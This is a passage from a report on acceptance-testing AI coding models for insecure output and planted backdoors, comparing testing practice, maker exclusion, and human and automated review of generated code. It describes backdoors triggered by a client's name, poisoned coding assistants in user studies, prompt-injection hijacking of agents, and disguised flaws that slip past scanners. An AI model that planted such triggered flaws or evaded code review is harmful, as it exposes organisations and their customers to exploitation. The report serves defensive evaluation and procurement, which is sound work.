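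> The team tested model M (weights hash on file) in coding agent A on 60 tasks from the payment and reporting systems. Of 12,000 answers, 240 were refusals and 960 did not work. Of the rest, 19% were insecure (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), compared with 21% for the current model. The difference was −2 points (−7 to +3), which meets the 8-point rule. No context or single task crossed the threshold for a second run. The test could easily have missed a difference of less than 10 points between contexts. The team did not test the vendor's API, languages other than Python and Java, sessions longer than one task, or the names of clients other than B. It found no sign of a backdoor in the ten contexts and has no evidence about other contexts.

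The list of omissions belongs next to the result, because a manager who reads only "passed" may assume the test covered everything. For the same reason, the list of contexts tested belongs next to "no backdoor found".

### When to test again

A major update to the agent justifies a new test even if the downloaded weights haven't changed, since Flood found a large difference between GPT-5.4 with and without Codex. Other reasons to retest are a new model version, a different provider or level of quantisation, a rewritten system prompt, or a new kind of work. For a new client whose name might interest an attacker, the team only needs to test one additional context.

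To detect unannounced changes to a model behind an API, the team can repeat the 60 neutral tasks every month, five times each, and compare the results with the original 1,200 generations. With these 300 new generations, the team would usually detect a change of about 6 points if it affected all tasks equally, or about 9 if the change varied by 20 points between tasks. At the 0.05 level, the team should expect a false alarm roughly every 20 months, so it should run a full test after any alarm before anyone blames the vendor. A monthly run in the neutral context can't reveal a new backdoor that responds to the organisation's name, but including one of the other contexts each month, in rotation, would give the team some chance of noticing one.

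### How this compares with published practice

NAAIMES's guidance comes closest to this procedure, but it excludes tests of coding agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and an acceptance test for insecure code is usually both. The guidance builds on a draft that NIST released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is partly for organisations that deploy AI and should help inform procurement. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives a four-stage method for designing a custom test. The method applies to any kind of AI system, so a team would still have to choose its own coding tasks, contexts and detectors.

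Government evaluations of particular models have mostly not tested whether the models write secure code. None of the benchmarks in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 scores the security of the code the model writes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well the model could attack software and networks, which is a different skill from writing secure code. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered performance, cost, security and censorship.

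The 12,000-generation plan contains no hostile text, so a team that adopts an agent needs a separate test of whether such text can hijack it. The team can borrow from CAISI's work, which tested whether hostile text in e-mails, calendars and documents could hijack an agent running GLM-5.2. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, but the model withstood fewer rounds of tailored attacks than the American closed models did.

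ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese institute, tested 15 code models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the published results are anonymous, so they do little to help a buyer choose between those models. CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in 2026.

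Other official guidance calls for checking code after the model has written it. *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, from the US Department of Defense, advises programmers to review generated code as they would a junior developer's. Defra requires generated code to pass the same security checks as handwritten code. Organisations need such checks whichever model they adopt, but the checks cover one change at a time and can't show that a model writes weaker code for a certain client.

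Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is a commercial test of 11 new models, meant to help companies choose their tools. It has 80 tasks, more than the 60 in this plan, but they are the same for every buyer and don't include the buyer's own customers or libraries.

Experiments or official guidance support repeated prompts, pilot runs, fixed settings, complete logs and human checks of automated scores. The figures of 60 tasks, ten contexts and an 8-point margin come from arithmetic and judgement, and no published trial shows how often a test like this would catch a planted flaw. A team can run a small trial itself. One colleague fine-tunes a small open-weight model to add a harmless marker to its code in a chosen context, as Mada did for about $30. The others then run the test without knowing which context triggers the marker. The marker represents a flaw that the detectors always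 recognise, so testers who miss it would probably also miss a real backdoor with the same trigger.

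## What should an organisation do when a test cannot clear a model?

A model can meet every criterion of the acceptance test and still have a backdoor that activates in a context the team never tried. The organisation then has to decide what to do without knowing whether the model has one. It could exclude models from makers it doesn't trust, accept any model that behaves well enough in tests, or treat all generated code as untrusted and check every change.

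### Excluding makers the organisation does not trust

Booz Allen recommends banning untrusted models, including the four Chinese ones it tested, from US government software and critical infrastructure, although it has no proof that anyone planted the flaws it found. It uses only American models in its own work. Gold is mainly concerned with coding agents, which run the commands a model returns. He thinks people should use a model or API in an agent only if they would just as willingly download and run any program from the same provider.

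The case for exclusion is strongest when the test is weak. Let π be the probability, before the test, that a model has a backdoor, and s the probability that the test would find it. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor becomes

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If π is 1% and the test would find 30% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor only to 0.7%. An untested model from a maker with much less reason to plant one, with π at 0.01%, would be a better choice. Nobody can measure π for a real maker, but an organisation that a hostile government might target has good reason to assume a higher value for companies that government can compel to cooperate.

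Booz Allen's own evidence supports a ban less well. In a webinar on the study, one of its specialists compared the code to a castle wall with weak mortar, not one with a secret gate. The comparison suggests generally weak code rather than a planted backdoor, and an ordinary acceptance test can measure that kind of weakness. The firm's summary calls the resulting code "untraceable and unmitigable", but in the webinar its speakers accepted that extra scanning and repair could reduce the risk. They worried more about Chinese models making decisions deep inside a system of many agents.

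An exclusion rule works only if the organisation knows who made the model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Booz Allen's speakers recalled a venture capitalist who denied using Chinese models for software development but said the firm used Kimi, a Moonshot model. Two congressional chairmen have proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models behind a product and their origins.

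Gold would trust fully open-source models, whose developers publish the training code and data so that others can reproduce the models. This would give investigators far more evidence to examine. However, few organisations could afford to repeat a large model's training, and an attacker can disguise poisoned samples in published data too.

### What exclusion costs

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating the use of Chinese open-weight models in American products. They found it widespread but hard to track, partly because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it.

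IANS reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company has paid the developers anything, so this use doesn't appear in sales figures. In July, Fortune (2026) named Siemens among the companies experimenting with Chinese models for daily operations. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters had adapted Qwen for document review and that the legal technology firm Harvey had built a model on Kimi K3.

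According to Luria, Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese model. Many of these downloads and fine-tuned models will be experiments, so the figures don't measure use in finished products.

Price is a large part of the appeal. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that the start-up Lindy saved millions of dollars by moving all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which it found ten times cheaper. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer estimates that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier models for many routine tasks.

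A company that already uses an excluded model also has to replace it. The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. But DoorDash told the committees it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and estimated six months for one that was part of a larger system. Replacing a model therefore seems easier than replacing network equipment, if the company knows where it uses the model. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere has also told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models.

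Excluding a model costs much less when the exclusion applies only to the tools programmers use. Gold notes that Anthropic and OpenAI sell flat-rate subscriptions at $100 and $200 a month that are enough for most full-time developers, although investors subsidise these prices. At the higher price, subscriptions for 50 programmers would cost $120,000 a year, which is small compared with their salaries.

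Using a cheaper model also saves little if people review its output. Haynes estimated that Fable 5.1's 156 working changes cost $672 to generate and $7,800 to review. A speaker in Booz Allen's webinar said Chinese models cost 16 cents on the dollar. At that price, generating the changes would cost about $108, saving $564, but 11 additional half-hour reviews would use up nearly all of the saving.

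### Judging a model by its behaviour

People who prefer to judge models by tested behaviour can reply that country of origin is a poor guide to ordinary flaws, which are certain to occur. Among the newest flagship models tested on CWEval, the models that wrote working but insecure code most and least often both came from American companies, Google and OpenAI. A buyer who chose by country alone could end up with twice as many flaws as necessary.

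Choosing a trusted maker doesn't rule out tampering either. Mada planted the same trigger in open-weight models from OpenAI and IBM as in those from Alibaba. Poisoned files could end up in any company's training data, because whoever publishes them can't control which developers collect them. Luria also points out that running a model on one's own servers doesn't protect against the insecure code it writes.

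Testing also lets a company use different models for different work. Eastern Mirror reports that DoorDash's internal code-review system gives harder tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this arrangement performed better and cost less than its previous one. Comparing results this way is sensible when choosing models for ordinary performance, but average performance would not reveal a backdoored reviewer that ignored flaws in one chosen project.

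An organisation can limit its approval to the kinds of work it tested, because it is risky to treat "no backdoor found" as approval for every use. For example, it might allow a model to write code for its reporting system, but not for its payment system until the team has tested the model on payment code. The tests may still have missed triggers that could appear in reporting work, so the decision also depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do there.

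### Do programmers notice bad suggestions?

An organisation that checks every code change doesn't need to know who made the model or what would trigger a planted vulnerability. The same checks also cover human mistakes and attacks that don't alter the model. In the experiments in *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), flaws entered the code through altered account settings or a malicious browser extension. No acceptance test of the model could have detected either route.

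The programmer who accepts a suggestion is usually its first reviewer, but most studies find that programmers do this review poorly. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers three short Python tasks. Ten used a poisoned tool that generated code from a description, ten used a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four security experts, and the researchers did not reveal that the tools were poisoned.

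The table shows the share of developers who submitted code with each flaw. The figures in brackets are the shares who introduced the flaw by accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Code generator | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
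| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Most developers using the generator skimmed its code and checked only that it worked. Those using the completion tool often copied code from the internet first, which gave the tool fewer chances to suggest code. The security experts did no better overall. One had already chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's suggestion of a weak one while fixing an unrelated error.

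Poisoning did not increase the rate of SQL injection, because nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote that flaw themselves. The clearest effect was on the encryption mode, where the rates were 80% and 11%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 200 experiments of this size. The gap for command injection, between 70% and 20%, is not statistically significant on its own. The developers may also have taken less care than usual, because the tasks were unrelated to their real work.

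Newer studies found similar behaviour. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), Park, Park and colleagues gave a poisoned assistant to 61 students, nearly all of whom had completed a security course. Of these, 58 submitted the insecure code on the encryption task, and 60 did so on a task that ran system commands. The three who avoided the encryption flaw had all said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but so had 28 of the 58 who submitted it. In the study by Ryu and colleagues, 17 of 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, missed the inserted flaws. Two noticed something odd, but neither recognised an attack.

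Telling programmers that security matters may not be enough to make their code secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) told 44 professionals that their code would be assessed for security. Only two explicitly considered security in their prompts to Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. In *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), 81.1% of the developers surveyed said they had seen insecure suggestions from tools that predict the next edit. Neither experience nor a security background alone was enough for them to recognise such suggestions.

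*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which draws on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, suggests that programmers who use AI assistants now leave security to the review stage. The assistants tended to write code with security gaps unless explicitly told to avoid them.

Reviewers later in the process also let flaws through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. Maintainers merged many flawed changes, and often rejected changes for reasons other than flaws, such as inactivity or missing tests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied changes that agents submitted without an explanation, and found that a change's effect on vulnerabilities did not influence whether maintainers accepted it. But only about 1.5% of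 those changes altered the number of vulnerabilities, so there was seldom an effect for reviewers to notice.

### When one change in thousands is bad

Automated checks aren't affected by fatigue or time pressure, but they still have to find a few planted flaws among many ordinary ones. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes with a code model, and a backdoor plants a flaw in two of them. The model also introduces ordinary flaws in 290 changes, or 2.9%, the rate estimated earlier for an organisation's recent work. A scanner finds 70% of flaws of either kind and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes.

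The scanner will flag about 203 ordinary flaws, 485 sound changes and one or two planted flaws. Reviewing these 690 alerts at ten minutes each takes 115 hours. In an acceptance test, the planted flaws would be hard to pick out from the other alerts. This matters much less once the model is in use, because a reviewer can fix a flaw without knowing that anyone planted it. However, the scanner will miss about 87 ordinary flaws and has about an even chance of missing at least one of the two planted ones.

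Checking in use also removes the need to guess the trigger. An acceptance test that never includes the trigger has no chance of a hit, however good the detector is. In the target's real work, the trigger is already in the files or prompts, so the detector gets a chance to catch the flaw every time the model writes it. If the backdoor plants k flaws, and the detector finds each one independently with probability d, then

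chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

chance of catching all of them = dᵏ

If there are five planted flaws and d, the chance of catching each one, is 0.7, the team will catch at least one 99.8% of the time but all five only 17% of the time. A single missed flaw may be enough for the attacker. If the attacker has disguised the flaws so that d is only 0.05, the model must write 14 of them before the team has an even chance of catching at least one. By then, about 13 would be in production.

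These figures are optimistic, because a scanner that lacks a rule for the planted flaw will miss it every time. Using detectors that work differently can help, and so can rescanning old code when better detectors appear. In one test, for example, GPT-5 mini recognised nearly all the disguised flaws, most of which GPT-4 had missed.

The team should record the model, prompt and project for each confirmed flaw. If one client's files contain more flaws than similar work for others, that client's name or code may be the trigger. The team can then run a paired test on it, which it could not do during the acceptance test because it had no clue to the trigger.

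Organisations can also make bad code easier to recognise. Ryu and colleagues point out that programmers have traditionally avoided many flaws by following a few safe practices without needing to understand every possible mistake. A company could require all database access to go through one library that only accepts parameterised queries, and automatically reject any change that bypasses it. Detecting a departure from one approved method is easier than recognising every form of SQL injection.

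None of this protects against a harmful command that a backdoored agent runs before anyone reviews its code. Limiting that risk requires running the agent on an isolated machine with no real credentials and little network access, whichever model it uses.

### Four kinds of software

A prototype that uses invented data needs few restrictions. If a team builds a trial version of a booking website on an isolated machine, a cheap model from an unfamiliar maker can do little harm. The danger comes if the prototype works well and someone connects it to real customers. The team should then put all the code, including code that has worked for months, through the checks it would use for a new product.

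For an internal tool, such as a staff holiday planner, a company can reasonably choose a model based on how it behaves in tests, because few outsiders can reach the tool and the company can scan each change cheaply. The company should still download the model from the original developer and verify the file's hash. It should also give the tool as little access as possible to other internal systems, because an intruder could otherwise use a flaw in the planner to reach the payroll.

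Payment software has many motivated attackers, and one missed flaw can cost a lot of money, so the company should combine acceptance testing with strict checks on every change, including exploit tests and a reviewer who didn't request the code. An AI reviewer from a different maker is less likely to share a backdoor with the model that wrote the code. The company could also consider excluding makers it has doubts about, since the programmers' subscriptions cost little compared with the review.

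For a defence system, excluding the model is the sensible starting point. A foreign intelligence service might have influence over the model's maker, the skill to hide a flaw from scanners, and the patience to wait years before using it, so neither a clean acceptance test nor a clean scan is strong evidence that the model is safe. One Booz Allen speaker advised companies whose end customer is the US government to choose American models, though the speakers did not settle whether small businesses should use Chinese ones for office productivity. The congressional chairmen also want Chinese-developed models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

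The defence organisation still needs to test the models it allows and check the code they write, because someone may have tampered with a trusted maker's model. It should also require suppliers to name the model behind every coding tool they use, since a subcontractor could otherwise bring in an excluded model under another name.
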